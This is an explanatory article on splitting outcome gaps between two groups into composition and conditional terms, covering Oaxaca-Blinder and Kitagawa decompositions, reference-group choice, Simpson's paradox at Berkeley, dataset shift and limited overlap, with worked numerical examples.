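# Splitting the gap between two groups by distribution shift, and reweighting to the features they share

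## What a raw gap between two groups mixes together

Two groups can differ in an average outcome, such as a wage, a death rate, an admission rate or a predictive model's error rate, for two reasons. Their members may have different characteristics, such as age or schooling, and people with the same characteristics may fare differently in one group than in the other. Statistical decomposition methods split the gap into a composition term, which comes from the differences in characteristics, and a conditional term, which comes from the differences in outcome at the same characteristics. The two averages alone are not enough to calculate these terms. Demographers, economists and machine-learning researchers all use such methods, under different names.

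### Groups, features and averages

The two groups being compared, A and B, can be any sets of cases, such as the men and women in a survey or the residents of two districts. Each case has a numerical outcome, Y, and recorded features, X. A yes-or-no outcome can be coded as 1 or 0, so if death is 1 and survival is 0, the mean outcome is the death rate. The gap is the mean outcome of B minus the mean outcome of A. A positive gap is therefore good for B if the outcome is a wage and bad if it is an error rate.

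The density p_A(x) describes how common the feature value x is in group A. For a feature with a few separate levels, it is the share of A's members at level x, and the shares add up to 1. For a continuous feature such as exact income, it is a curve, and the area under it between two incomes is the share of members who earn between those amounts. The expectation E_A[Y] is the average of Y over the members of A. The conditional mean outcome, R_A(x) = E_A[Y | X = x], is the average of Y over only the members of A with features x; the vertical bar means "given". Group B has its own p_B(x) and R_B(x).

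A short piece of bookkeeping connects these quantities. To find the mean of group A, add up everybody's outcome and divide by the number of members. The adding can go in batches, one for each feature value, and each batch contributes its number of members times their average outcome. Division by the size of the group turns the numbers of members into shares:

mean of A = Σ p_A(x) R_A(x)

The sum runs over all feature values in the group, and for continuous features it becomes an integral. A group's mean is therefore the average of its own R(x) over its own features. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, a history of such methods, write the crude death rate of a population in just this form: the share of people in each age group, times the death rate at that age, summed over the ages. The gap is then

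gap = Σ p_B(x) R_B(x) − Σ p_A(x) R_A(x)

Both the weights and the conditional means change from one sum to the other, and that is the mixture in a raw gap. (R_A(x) has a value only where somebody in A has features x, which becomes a difficulty when some features occur in only one group.)

### A model's errors as the outcome

The same arithmetic applies to a "performance gap" between two groups, where the outcome Y is a model's loss rather than something that happens to a person. Suppose a model f takes the features x of a case and predicts the true answer, called the label. A loss function scores the prediction f(x) against the label. The 0-1 loss, which *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) describes as a common choice for classification, is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so its average over a group is the group's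 error rate. With the loss as Y, R_A(x) is the model's average loss on members of A with features x.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) work through such a case in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict from demographic information whether a person has a job. It was correct for about 70% of people in West Virginia and about 61% in Maryland. With West Virginia as group A and Maryland as group B, the error rates are about 30% and 39%, a gap of about 9 percentage points. Here the groups are a training population and a target population, where the model would be used, but they could also be two demographic groups within one state.

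Maryland may have more people of the kinds whose employment the model predicts badly even in West Virginia. Or people with the same demographics may have different chances of having a job in the two states. The model makes the same prediction for the same features in either state, so if its error rate for people with those features differs between the states, their employment rate must differ too. If the difference comes from the mix of people, Cai and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to refit the model with the West Virginia data reweighted to resemble Maryland. If employment differs among similar people, they suggest that the modeler may need new labeled data from Maryland, or additional features that account for the difference.

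### Example 1

A small invented example has the same structure. The outcome is an error rate, and the only feature has two levels, low and high.

| Feature level | Share of group A | Share of group B | Error rate in A | Error rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Whole group | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The mean of A is 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.13. The mean of B is 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.31. The gap is 0.18.

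The groups have the same error rate at the low level. At the high level, B's error rate is twice A's, and a much larger share of B is at that level. An auditor who sees only the mean error rates, 0.13 for A and 0.31 for B, cannot tell this, because very different tables produce the same means. For example, both groups could have error rates of 0.10 at the low level and 0.40 at the high level, with 10% of A and 70% of B at the high level, so members of A and B with the same feature would face the same error rate. Or both groups could be 70% low and 30% high, with error rates of 0.10 and 0.20 for A and 0.28 and 0.38 for B. In that case, the whole gap would come from different error rates for people with the same feature.

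### Berkeley admissions, 1973

A raw gap can also point the opposite way from the gaps within feature levels. The best-known case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for the fall of 1973. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examined 12,763 applications to 101 departments and programs. The university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and about 35% of the 4,321 women. If men and women had had equal chances across the whole campus, 277 more women would have been admitted, a shortfall far too large to be luck.

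Faculty in the departments make most of these decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 they could test, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, 26 fewer in all, and six had admitted significantly fewer men, 64 fewer in all. The four departments that admitted fewer women therefore account for only a small part of the overall shortfall of 277 women.

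The explanation was that women generally applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. They made up almost two thirds of applicants to English and 2% of applicants to mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues illustrate the effect with two imaginary departments. "Machismatics" admits half of its 400 male and half of its 200 female applicants. "Social warfare" admits a third of its 150 men and a third of its 450 women. Each department admits men and women at the same rate, yet together they admit 45% of the men and 38% of the women.

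The real figures for the six largest departments go further than that. The University of Pennsylvania's teaching page *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* reproduces them from a statistics textbook.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women minus men, in points | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | +20 | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | +5 | 560 | 25 |
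| C | 37% | 34% | −3 | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | +2 | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | −4 | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | +1 | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | −15 | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Here the men are the first group, the women are the second, and the department is the feature. The raw gap is −15 points. Yet women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments, and at a rate only 3 or 4 points lower in the other two. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. About half of the men had applied to departments A and B, the two easiest to enter, compared with 7% of the women.

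A companion page from the University of Pennsylvania weights each department's admission rates for men and women by that department's share of all applicants. The average admission rate is then 39% for men and 43% for women, so the gap changes sign. But nearly all of the 4-point difference comes from department A, where women's admission rate was 20 points higher than men's but women submitted only 108 applications. The differences in the other five departments nearly cancel. The six departments are therefore good evidence that the raw gap is misleading, but weaker evidence that admissions favored women.

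Bickel and colleagues calculated how many women the whole campus would be expected to admit by multiplying each department's overall admission rate by the number of women who applied there and adding up the results. The campus admitted 1,493 women, 60 more than the expected 1,433, a surplus that chance alone would produce about 3 times in 1,000. In the four preceding years, the difference ranged from 4 fewer women than expected to 25 more, all well within the range of chance.

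Their conclusion that the campus did not discriminate against women rests on an assumption: that the men and women who applied to a department were equally well qualified. Checking it was impractical, and if the women were in fact the stronger candidates, equal admission rates would themselves point to bias. Nor did Bickel and colleagues think that the choice of department made the raw gap harmless. They argued that schooling and socialization steered women toward crowded and poorly funded fields, partly by leaving them with less mathematics. Their analysis locates the disadvantage before the application, where an admissions committee has no say. (Many textbooks add that somebody sued Berkeley over the figures. Nobody did, according to The Refsmmat Report's *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016); Bickel recalled only that an associate dean feared a lawsuit.)

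### From death rates to dataset shift

Giving two populations the same weights was by then an old idea. Keiding and Clayton begin their account with a dispute at the Statistical Society of London in the winter of 1843–44. Chadwick had proposed comparing the health of districts by average age at death. The actuary Neison objected that no two districts had the same mix of ages, and recalculated the average as if a district had the capital's age distribution. Demographers now call this direct standardization, and the official mortality reports for England and Wales used it routinely from 1883. The Danish statistician Westergaard showed in 1882 how much the result depends on which features enter the calculation. There had been 341 deaths among Danish doctors. The expected number was 301 using national death rates by age, but 392 using separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the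 countryside, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession by the first calculation and a healthy one by the second.

Standardization yields comparable rates. In 1955 the Chicago sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa used it to split the difference between two crude rates into a component for the group-specific rates and a component for the makeup of the populations. In 1973 the economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca separately published a version for wages. It uses linear regression, an equation that predicts the wage from a worker's characteristics, so it can handle continuous features and outcomes. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) report in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that neither Blinder nor Oaxaca knew of Kitagawa's work. They show that the two methods give identical results when the outcome is yes-or-no, the features are categories, and the analyst chooses the same weights for both. Economists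 call the composition term the explained part of a gap and the conditional term the unexplained part. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, an analysis of ethnic and gender gaps in the United Kingdom, uses the same terms and warns that the unexplained part also includes the contribution of unobserved factors.

Machine-learning researchers came to the distinction through models that failed on new data. Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000, according to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023). For problems in which the features determine the label, Moreno-Torres and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of the features while the distribution of the label given the features stays the same. In concept shift, which earlier writers mostly called concept drift, the distribution of the label given the features changes while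 the distribution of the features stays the same. Earlier usage was loose, and one definition of covariate shift in their survey describes a change in the label's relation to the features. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case in which both change at once because they considered it rarer and too hard to solve. Cai and colleagues, who call the two kinds "X shift" and "Y | X shift", consider the mixed case normal in practice and ask how much of the lost performance is due to each. Example 1 is also a mixed case, since both the shares and the error rate at the high level differ between its groups.

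## Splitting the gap into two terms, and the choice of reference group

In Example 1, group B has more people at the high level than group A and a higher error rate there, and these two differences together produce the gap of 0.18. To measure their contributions separately, an analyst changes one and holds the other fixed. This requires a third mean, the mean outcome group B would have if its members kept their own features but had group A's conditional mean outcomes. Nobody observes this mean directly.

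counterfactual mean = Σ p_B(x) R_A(x)

Adding this quantity to the gap and subtracting it again leaves the gap unchanged, but the sums now pair off into two differences:

gap = [Σ p_B(x) R_A(x) − Σ p_A(x) R_A(x)] + [Σ p_B(x) R_B(x) − Σ p_B(x) R_A(x)]

Within the first pair of brackets only the features change, from A's to B's, and the conditional means stay at A's values. Within the second only the conditional means change, and the features stay at B's. The first difference is the composition term and the second is the conditional term:

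gap = Σ [p_B(x) − p_A(x)] R_A(x) + Σ p_B(x) [R_B(x) − R_A(x)]

Group A is the reference group because the composition term uses A's conditional means throughout. The identity follows from algebra alone and holds for any outcome, provided that every feature value found in B also occurs in A.

Nothing in the algebra favors A. The other counterfactual mean, Σ p_A(x) R_B(x), gives A's features the conditional means of B, and the same steps then make B the reference group:

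gap = Σ [p_B(x) − p_A(x)] R_B(x) + Σ p_A(x) [R_B(x) − R_A(x)]

Giesecke and Jann (2024), in *Decomposition Methods in the Social Sciences*, explain the two conditional terms using a wage gap between women (here group A) and men (group B). With men as the reference group, the term is how much higher women's average wage would be if employers paid women like men. With women as the reference group, it is how much lower men's average wage would be if employers paid men like women.

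### The linear form

The regression version of Blinder and Oaxaca replaces the conditional means with straight lines, R_A(x) = α_A + β_A x and R_B(x) = α_B + β_B x. The intercept α is the mean outcome at x = 0, and the slope β is the change in the mean outcome for each unit of x. The average of a straight line over a group equals its height at the group's average feature, μ_A or μ_B, so the sums shrink to a few products:

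gap = (μ_B − μ_A) β_A + [(α_B − α_A) + μ_B (β_B − β_A)], with A as reference

gap = (μ_B − μ_A) β_B + [(α_B − α_A) + μ_A (β_B − β_A)], with B as reference

With several features, the analyst multiplies the difference in each feature's average between the two groups by that feature's slope in the reference group, then adds the products to get the composition term.

### Example 1 in both directions

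With A as reference, the counterfactual mean in Example 1 is 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.17. With B as reference, it is 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.19. The actual means are 0.13 for A and 0.31 for B.

| Reference group | Composition term | Conditional term | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.17 − 0.13 = 0.04 | 0.31 − 0.17 = 0.14 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.31 − 0.19 = 0.12 | 0.19 − 0.13 = 0.06 | 0.18 |

Two auditors can split the same gap differently without either making a mistake, because the split depends on which group they take as the reference. An auditor who takes A attributes 78% of the gap to different error rates for people with the same feature, while one who takes B attributes two thirds of it to the mix of people.

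The share of people at the high level is 0.40 larger in B than in A. At A's error rates, the high level's error rate is 0.10 above the low level's, so the larger share adds 0.04 to the gap. At B's error rates, the difference between the levels is 0.30, so the larger share adds 0.12. The conditional term also depends on the reference group, because the high level's error rate is 0.20 higher in B than in A, and this difference is weighted by the share of people at that level, which is 70% in B and 30% in A.

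The two versions differ by 0.08, which is 0.40 × 0.20, the change in the share multiplied by the change in the error rate. In general the difference is the interaction

Σ [p_B(x) − p_A(x)] [R_B(x) − R_A(x)]

The interaction arises only when the feature distribution and the conditional means both differ between the groups, so it can't be attributed to either difference alone. Taking A as the reference puts the interaction into the conditional term, and taking B puts it into the composition term. If either the feature distribution or the conditional means were the same in both groups, the interaction would be zero and the choice of reference would not matter.

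Economists call this the index number problem, after a difficulty in measuring inflation. A household's spending can rise because it buys more or because prices go up. To isolate the effect of prices, a statistician has to fix the basket of goods, using either last year's or this year's, and the two usually give different inflation rates. In a decomposition, the shares of people correspond to the quantities and the conditional means correspond to the prices.

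The choice of reference group can change what a study appears to find. *Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010) splits the wage gap between American men and women in a survey for the year 2000. The gap was 0.233 on a logarithmic scale, so men's typical pay was about 26% higher. Using the men's coefficients, differences in features, mostly in lifetime work experience, accounted for 0.197 of the gap, and the remaining 0.036 was too small to distinguish from zero. Using the women's coefficients, the unexplained part was larger and statistically significant.

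### When the two references disagree about the sign

Analysts often draw conclusions from the sign of each term. For instance, if the explained part of a mortality gap is positive, they infer that the group with more deaths had riskier patients. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) knew of no earlier study of whether the choice of reference group can reverse such conclusions, so they looked for reversals in real data in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*.

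They used the records of 3,429 intensive-care patients. The outcome was death in hospital, the groups were men and women, and the features were age, type of unit, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and urine output at admission. To imitate the data that different analysts might have, they formed 139 overlapping subsets. Some contained only patients in one band of age or heart rate, or in one type of unit; 100 were random samples of half or 30% of the patients. In each subset they estimated the conditional means of men and women with five types of model and calculated the split both ways. The most complex model was TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables of data.

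| Model | Subsets with a sign flip, out of 139 | Flips significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 62 | 10 |
| TabPFN | 76 | 19 |

A flip here means that the explained part, the unexplained part or both were positive with one reference and negative with the other. In the last column, Quintero and colleagues call a flip significant if at least one of the two estimates differs reliably from zero, so the other may be indistinguishable from zero. The subsets also share patients, so the counts are not 139 independent pieces of evidence.

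Changing the reference group can flip the sign of the explained part, as it does for the 816 patients whose heart rate was above the median but below the top quarter. In this subset, men's mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. With women as the reference, linear regression gives an explained part of 0.021, which suggests that men arrived in worse condition and that a clinician should look at what happened to them before admission. With men as the reference, the explained part is −0.007, and the same differences in condition appear to favor men slightly.

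Most of this reversal comes from age and temperature. The men were on average 3.9 years older. Among the women, mortality was 0.39 percentage points higher per year of age, so the age difference adds about 0.015 to the explained part when we use the women's slopes. Among the men, mortality hardly changed with age, so the age difference adds about zero when we use theirs. The men were also slightly warmer, and in their regression a higher temperature went with lower mortality, which makes the explained part negative.

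However, this subset is weak evidence of a true reversal. The −0.007 has a standard error of about 0.01, and the 3.5-point gap could also be due to chance. The neural network, XGBoost and TabPFN all gave a positive explained part with either reference group, so the sign change in the linear fit may be partly due to fitting straight lines to noisy data.

### Why more data and better models do not settle it

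Noise and badly fitting models cannot be the whole explanation, because Quintero and colleagues also constructed an example with neither. The outcome is systolic blood pressure and the only feature is body mass index (BMI). Group A has good access to care and an average BMI of 25, and its mean blood pressure at a given BMI is exactly 110.4 + 1.0 × BMI. Group B has poorer access and an average BMI of 27, and its mean blood pressure at a given BMI is exactly 100 + 1.4 × BMI. The groups' overall mean blood pressures are 135.4 and 137.8, a gap of 2.4.

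With A as reference, the composition term is 2.0 and the conditional term is 0.4. With B as reference, they are 2.8 and −0.4. B's poorer care therefore appears to raise its blood pressure in the first version and lower it in the second. The sign changes because the two lines cross at a BMI of 26. Mean blood pressure is 0.4 higher in B than in A at a BMI of 27, and 0.4 lower at a BMI of 25. Each conditional term is correct for the people it averages over, so a larger sample or a more flexible model would improve the estimates without removing the disagreement.

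If R_B(x) is above R_A(x) at every feature value, the conditional term is positive under either reference group, though its size can differ. Example 1 nearly meets this condition, because its error rates differ only at the high level, and its conditional term is positive under both references. The composition term can still change sign with the reference group, even when this condition holds. In the linear form, this happens when the group difference in features raises the predicted outcome under one group's slopes and lowers it under the other's.

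The two references can disagree by any amount. In another constructed case, the gap is 1, but the explained part is 11 with one reference and −9 with the other. Sign changes don't require finely tuned numbers either. Quintero and colleagues proved that, across the space of all linear models whose intercepts and slopes lie within a fixed range, the explained part changes sign in exactly half. For the unexplained part, the share exceeds 40% with even a modest number of features and approaches half as the number grows.

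These fractions do not predict how often the problem will arise in real studies. They assume that the slopes of the two groups are unrelated, and so equally likely to agree or differ in sign, but a risk factor for men is usually one for women too. In the intensive-care data, linear regression flipped the explained part in only 11 of the 139 subsets. Complex models also do not always produce more flips. When Quintero and colleagues compared incomes within 217 subgroups of American workers, linear regression produced 35 flips and boosted decision trees 29.

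### Reporting both, averaging and pooling

Quintero and colleagues recommend that analysts always report both directions. This requires no extra models, since both splits use the same two fitted models, and it prevents analysts from reporting only the more convenient answer. However, the reader gets two splits and no way to decide between them. Analysts can also report the interaction separately. The gap in Example 1 then splits into 0.04 for composition, 0.06 for the conditional means and 0.08 for the interaction, but this leaves nearly half of the gap attributed to neither composition nor the conditional means alone.

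Sometimes the question being asked determines the reference group. For example, a developer who wants to know how a new mix of people would change a model's error rate, if nothing else changed, should hold the training population's conditional means fixed. Fortin and colleagues treat the choice in general as one of finding a meaningful counterfactual, and warn that "There will be no right answer." Quintero and colleagues are less hopeful, and in a comparison of two hospitals they see no reason to call one direction more natural, or even to think that the two directions answer different policy questions.

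Averaging the two directions gives a single split. This follows from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint result among contributors by averaging each one's contribution over every order in which they could join. Two references give two orders, so the rule reduces to a simple average. Kitagawa had already reached the same split in a different way. In the formulas in Oaxaca and Sierminska, her composition component multiplies the difference in shares by the average of the two groups' rates, and her rate component multiplies the difference in rates by the average of the two groups' shares. For Example 1, these components are 0.08 and 0.10, and each includes half of the interaction.

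The average hides any disagreement between the two directions, although its symmetry is attractive. In the heart-rate subset, the directions give 0.021 and −0.007, which average to 0.007. The average would be the same if both directions gave 0.007, but that result would support a much firmer conclusion.

Pooled methods construct a new reference from both groups. In wage studies, this reference is often meant to approximate what employers would pay if they did not discriminate, which need not match the current pay of either men or women. Quintero and colleagues object that this replaces one arbitrary choice with another, since there are many ways to pool. They add that a justification based on the labor market may not apply in other settings. For example, it is hard to say what the non-discriminatory relation between heart rate and death would be.

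### A family of references

Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, showed that the main proposals belong to one family. Let Y(1) be the outcome a person has, or would have, as a member of group 1, and Y(0) the outcome as a member of group 0. The reference outcome is a mixture of the two:

reference outcome = w(x) Y(1) + (1 − w(x)) Y(0)

The weight w(x) lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the person's features. With group 1 as B and group 0 as A, and assuming that people with the same features are comparable across the groups, the reference has the conditional mean w(x) R_B(x) + (1 − w(x)) R_A(x). The composition term is the difference in shares multiplied by this mixture, and the rest of the gap is

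conditional term = Σ p_B(x) [1 − w(x)] [R_B(x) − R_A(x)] + Σ p_A(x) w(x) [R_B(x) − R_A(x)]

Every member of the family therefore averages the same differences, R_B(x) − R_A(x), and w(x) only determines how much each feature value counts. Setting w(x) to 0 or 1 gives the two Oaxaca-Blinder versions. In 1983 the economist Reimers proposed one half, which gives the same split as averaging the two directions. In 1988 Cotton proposed B's share of all the cases. Neumark's proposal, from the same year, lets the weight vary with x by setting w(x) to the membership probability e(x), which is B's share of the cases with features x.

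The table applies the five choices to Example 1, with groups of equal size, and to a German wage gap of 0.205 on the log scale. Giesecke and Jann calculated the German figures from a 2015 survey, using years of education and work experience as the features. Women are group A and men are group B.

| Reference | w(x) | Example 1: composition, conditional | German wages: explained, unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
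| Group A alone | 0 | 0.040, 0.140 | 0.074, 0.131 |
| Group B alone | 1 | 0.120, 0.060 | 0.090, 0.115 |
| Reimers | 1/2 | 0.080, 0.100 | 0.082, 0.123 |
| Cotton | B's share of all cases | 0.080, 0.100 | 0.083, 0.123 |
| Neumark | e(x) | 0.096, 0.084 | 0.095, 0.110 |

The choice of reference matters little for the German data, where the explained part is between 36% and 46% of the gap under every reference. But Neumark's figure of 0.095 is higher than the figure with either group alone. This can happen only when the weight changes with the features, because a constant weight always gives a result between those two.

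Neumark derived the proposal from a model of employers. Using men's wages as the reference assumes that employers only discriminate against women, while using women's wages assumes that they only favor men. Neumark allowed for both, so the reference wage for each type of work is the average of men's and women's wages, weighted by how many of each do that work. Flachaire and Picard point out that this model becomes less plausible when an analyst adds many features, because it treats each combination of features as a tiny, separate labor market and assumes that workers do not move between them. Cotton's constant weight corresponds to the opposite extreme, in which workers move freely and the total wage bill stays the same. Flachaire and Picard suspect that neither reference is the most realistic.

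### Neumark's reference where one group is rare

Neumark's choice also has a statistical advantage. Suppose 100 cases share certain features, 95 of them from B and 5 from A. With A as the reference, the analyst needs A's mean outcome at these features for all 95 members of B. The analyst can extrapolate from a model fitted to the rest of A, with little data to check the result. Alternatively, the analyst can weight each of the five cases from A to represent 19 cases from B, but then one unusual person among the five can shift the overall estimate.

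With Neumark's weight, the reference at these features is 0.95 R_B(x) + 0.05 R_A(x). This is simply the average outcome of the 100 cases without regard to group, which the analyst can estimate well. The poorly known R_A(x) enters with a weight of only 0.05. In the reweighting version of the calculation, each case from A receives the weight e(x) = 0.95 and each case from B receives 1 − e(x) = 0.05, apart from a constant factor common to all cases. No weight can explode, because the calculation never divides by a membership probability. If p(x) is the share of all cases with features x and π is B's share of all cases, then

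conditional term = Σ p(x) e(x) [1 − e(x)] [R_B(x) − R_A(x)] / [π (1 − π)]

Statisticians call the product e(x)[1 − e(x)] the overlap weight. It is largest where the groups are equally common and falls toward zero where one of them is rare.

### Does it shrink the unexplained part?

Critics object that Neumark's method makes differences between the groups look explained when they are not. Giesecke and Jann illustrate this with a simple wage model in which experience raises pay equally for men and women, but women earn a fixed amount less at every level of experience. Men have more experience on average, so a pooled regression that leaves out sex attributes part of their fixed pay advantage to experience. The slope on experience is then too steep, and the explained part of the gap is too large because it includes some of the effect of sex.

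Flachaire and Picard reject one part of this criticism and accept another. The pooled slope is a biased estimate of the effect of experience on pay, but Neumark's reference doesn't use that effect. It uses the average wage of everybody with given features, which a pooled regression with the right functional form estimates correctly. The shrinkage is real, but it comes from the quantity Neumark chose, not from an error in estimating it. When R_B(x) − R_A(x) is the same at every feature value, every constant weight gives exactly that difference as the conditional term, while Neumark's weight gives the difference multiplied by 1 − R²_D. R²_D is the average membership probability among members of B minus the average among members of A. It is 0 when the features carry no information about group and approaches 1 when they nearly separate the groups.

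With the shares from Example 1 and groups of equal size, the two averages are 0.58 and 0.42, so R²_D is 0.16. If B's error rate were 0.20 higher than A's at both levels, Neumark's conditional term would be 0.168. The remaining 0.032 would go into the composition term, even though the error rates of people with the same feature would differ by the full 0.20 between the groups.

A feature that predicts the group but has no bearing on the outcome makes this worse. Flachaire and Picard give the example of hair length in a study of pay. Because hair length helps to tell women from men, adding it would push Neumark's unexplained part toward zero. It would not change the unexplained part if either group alone were the reference, though it could make estimation harder. Flachaire and Picard advise analysts who use Neumark's reference to report R²_D and leave out such features.

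When the difference between the groups varies with the features, Neumark's unexplained part need not be the smallest. It equals 1 − R²_D times an average difference that gives most weight to features common in both groups. In one invented case, R²_D is about 0.59, so the shrinkage is strong, but the average is 0.81, which makes Neumark's unexplained part 0.33. With each group alone as the reference, the unexplained part is 0.21 and 0.13. Such examples show that Neumark's reference does not always understate the unexplained part, but they do not show how often it does so in practice.

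The usual correction adds an indicator for group membership to the pooled regression and takes its coefficient as the unexplained part. Fortin and colleagues prefer this to Neumark's original version. In their American wage data, the corrected unexplained part is 0.092, compared with 0.036 at the men's coefficients. In the German data it is 0.123, almost the same as with the Reimers and Cotton methods. Flachaire and Picard advise against the correction unless the relations are linear and the group difference is constant. The correction removes the shrinkage factor, but what remains may not correspond to any reference in the family. In the invented case, the corrected figure is 0.81, and one would have to weight Y(1) by about 1.9 and Y(0) by about −0.9 at some feature values to get it from a reference outcome.

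## Features found in only one group

With A as the reference, the two-term split depends on the counterfactual mean Σ p_B(x) R_A(x). If B has members at some x and A has none, R_A(x) is undefined there. A's own mean is unaffected, because A's share at x is zero. But the counterfactual mean weights R_A(x) by B's share at x, which is above zero, so the counterfactual mean and both terms of the split are undefined.

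Statisticians call the feature values that occur in a group its support, and the values that occur in both groups the common support. When A is the reference, B's support must lie within A's, but A may have feature values that B lacks. An analyst can sometimes avoid the problem by using the group with the wider support as the reference. This fails when each group has feature values that the other lacks. Modenesi (2024), in *Advancing Distribution Decomposition Methods Beyond Common Supports*, found this in American data on household wealth from 1984 to 1994. Some black households had average labor incomes near zero, lower than those of any white household, and many white households at the top of the income range had no black counterparts.

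### Example 2

A second invented example has the same difficulty. The outcome is again an error rate, and the feature has four levels.

| Feature level | Share of group A | Share of group B | Error rate in A | Error rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.05 | none |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.40 | none | 0.40 |
| Whole group | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

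The gap is 0.19. Let r be the error rate that members of A would have at level 4. With A as the reference, the counterfactual mean is 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.40 × r = 0.10 + 0.4r, so

composition term = 0.4r

conditional term = 0.19 − 0.4r

Because r is an error rate, it can be anything from 0 to 1. If r is 0, the whole gap is conditional. If r is 1, the composition term is 0.40 and the conditional term is −0.21, which would mean that the model makes mistakes less often on B than on similar members of A. The conditional term changes sign at r = 0.475. Levels 2 and 3 determine only 0.03 of the conditional term, because they contain 60% of B and B's error rate is 0.05 higher at both.

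With B as the reference, the unknown is s, B's error rate at level 1. The conditional term is then 0.01 + 0.4s, which is positive but could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.41.

Both intervals are 0.4 wide, which is the share of the group that has no counterparts multiplied by the range of the outcome. A larger sample from the same two populations would not narrow them. If only 1% of B were outside A's support, the interval for an error rate would be 0.01 wide. Wages have no upper limit, so even 1% would leave one end of the interval unbounded.

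Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove the general result. Probability theory defines the conditional probability of an outcome in A only where A has members, so two functions that agree there and differ elsewhere are equally valid versions of it. If B has members where A has none, the average of this conditional probability over B is arbitrary, and so is any measure of conditional shift that uses the average. An earlier bound on a model's error in a new population used the smaller of two such measures, one averaged over each group. Taking the smaller does not help when each group has members where the other has none, as in Example 2.

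An analyst who wants a single number has to add an assumption or change the question. One option is to compare both groups on a shared distribution, which gives weight only to feature values found in both. The other options below are older or more common, except for optimal transport, which is recent.

### Extending a regression

Flachaire and Picard describe extrapolation as the standard solution in classical decompositions. The analyst fits a regression to A's members and uses it to predict R_A(x) at features that A lacks. Analysts often do this without noticing, because the linear formula for the composition term needs only A's slope and the two groups' average features, so it gives an answer whether or not the supports match.

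In Example 2, the average level is 1.8 in A and 3.2 in B. A straight line fitted to A's members rises by about 0.071 per level, so the composition term is 1.4 × 0.071 = 0.10 and the conditional term is 0.09. Both terms depend on the choice of model.

| Assumption about A at level 4 | r | Composition term | Conditional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Same error rate as at level 3 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
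| Straight line fitted to A | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Parabola through A's three error rates | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Error rate doubles at each level | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Only errors | 1 | 0.40 | −0.21 |

The parabola and the doubling curve fit A's three error rates exactly, and the straight line comes within 0.015 of each. A's records therefore give little reason to prefer one of the three, although the conditional term is three times as large with the line as with the doubling curve. A decision tree would typically give the second row, because its predictions stay constant beyond the last data point. Flachaire and Picard consider linear models smoother than most machine-learning methods in regions without data, but add that nobody can properly check the extrapolation there. An analyst with a theory of why errors rise with the level could defend one of the curves, but otherwise the result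 depends largely on the choice of model.

### Dropping cases with extreme membership probabilities

Trimming removes cases that have few or no counterparts in the other group. Analysts usually identify them by the membership probability e(x), which is 0 where only A has members and 1 where only B does. If the groups in Example 2 are equally large, e(x) is 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 at the four levels, so trimming removes levels 1 and 4.

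Researchers had long chosen the cutoff by habit. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with Limited Overlap in Estimation of Average Treatment Effects*, asked which cutoff gives the most precise estimate. They studied treatments, so their groups are treated and untreated people, and the difference at given features corresponds to R_B(x) − R_A(x). Suppose n cases have features x, and individual outcomes vary around their mean with variance σ² in both groups. About n e(x) of the cases are from B and n[1 − e(x)] from A, so the variance of the estimated difference is

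σ² / (n e(x)) + σ² / (n [1 − e(x)]) = σ² / (n e(x) [1 − e(x)])

This is 4σ²/n where the groups are equally common, about 11σ²/n where e(x) is 0.1, and about 101σ²/n where it is 0.01. Dropping the cases with extreme e(x) makes the sample smaller, which lowers precision, but it also removes the differences that are hardest to estimate. In an earlier version of the article, *Moving the Goalposts* (2006), Crump and colleagues show that the best compromise is to keep cases with e(x) between α and 1 − α, where

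1 / [α (1 − α)] = 2 × average of 1 / (e(x) [1 − e(x)]) over the cases kept

The analyst keeps every case if none has a value of 1 / (e(x) [1 − e(x)]) above twice the overall average. For many distributions, keeping cases with e(x) between 0.1 and 0.9 comes close to the best rule. The analyst can apply either rule before looking at outcomes, which removes one chance to pick a sample that gives a desired result.

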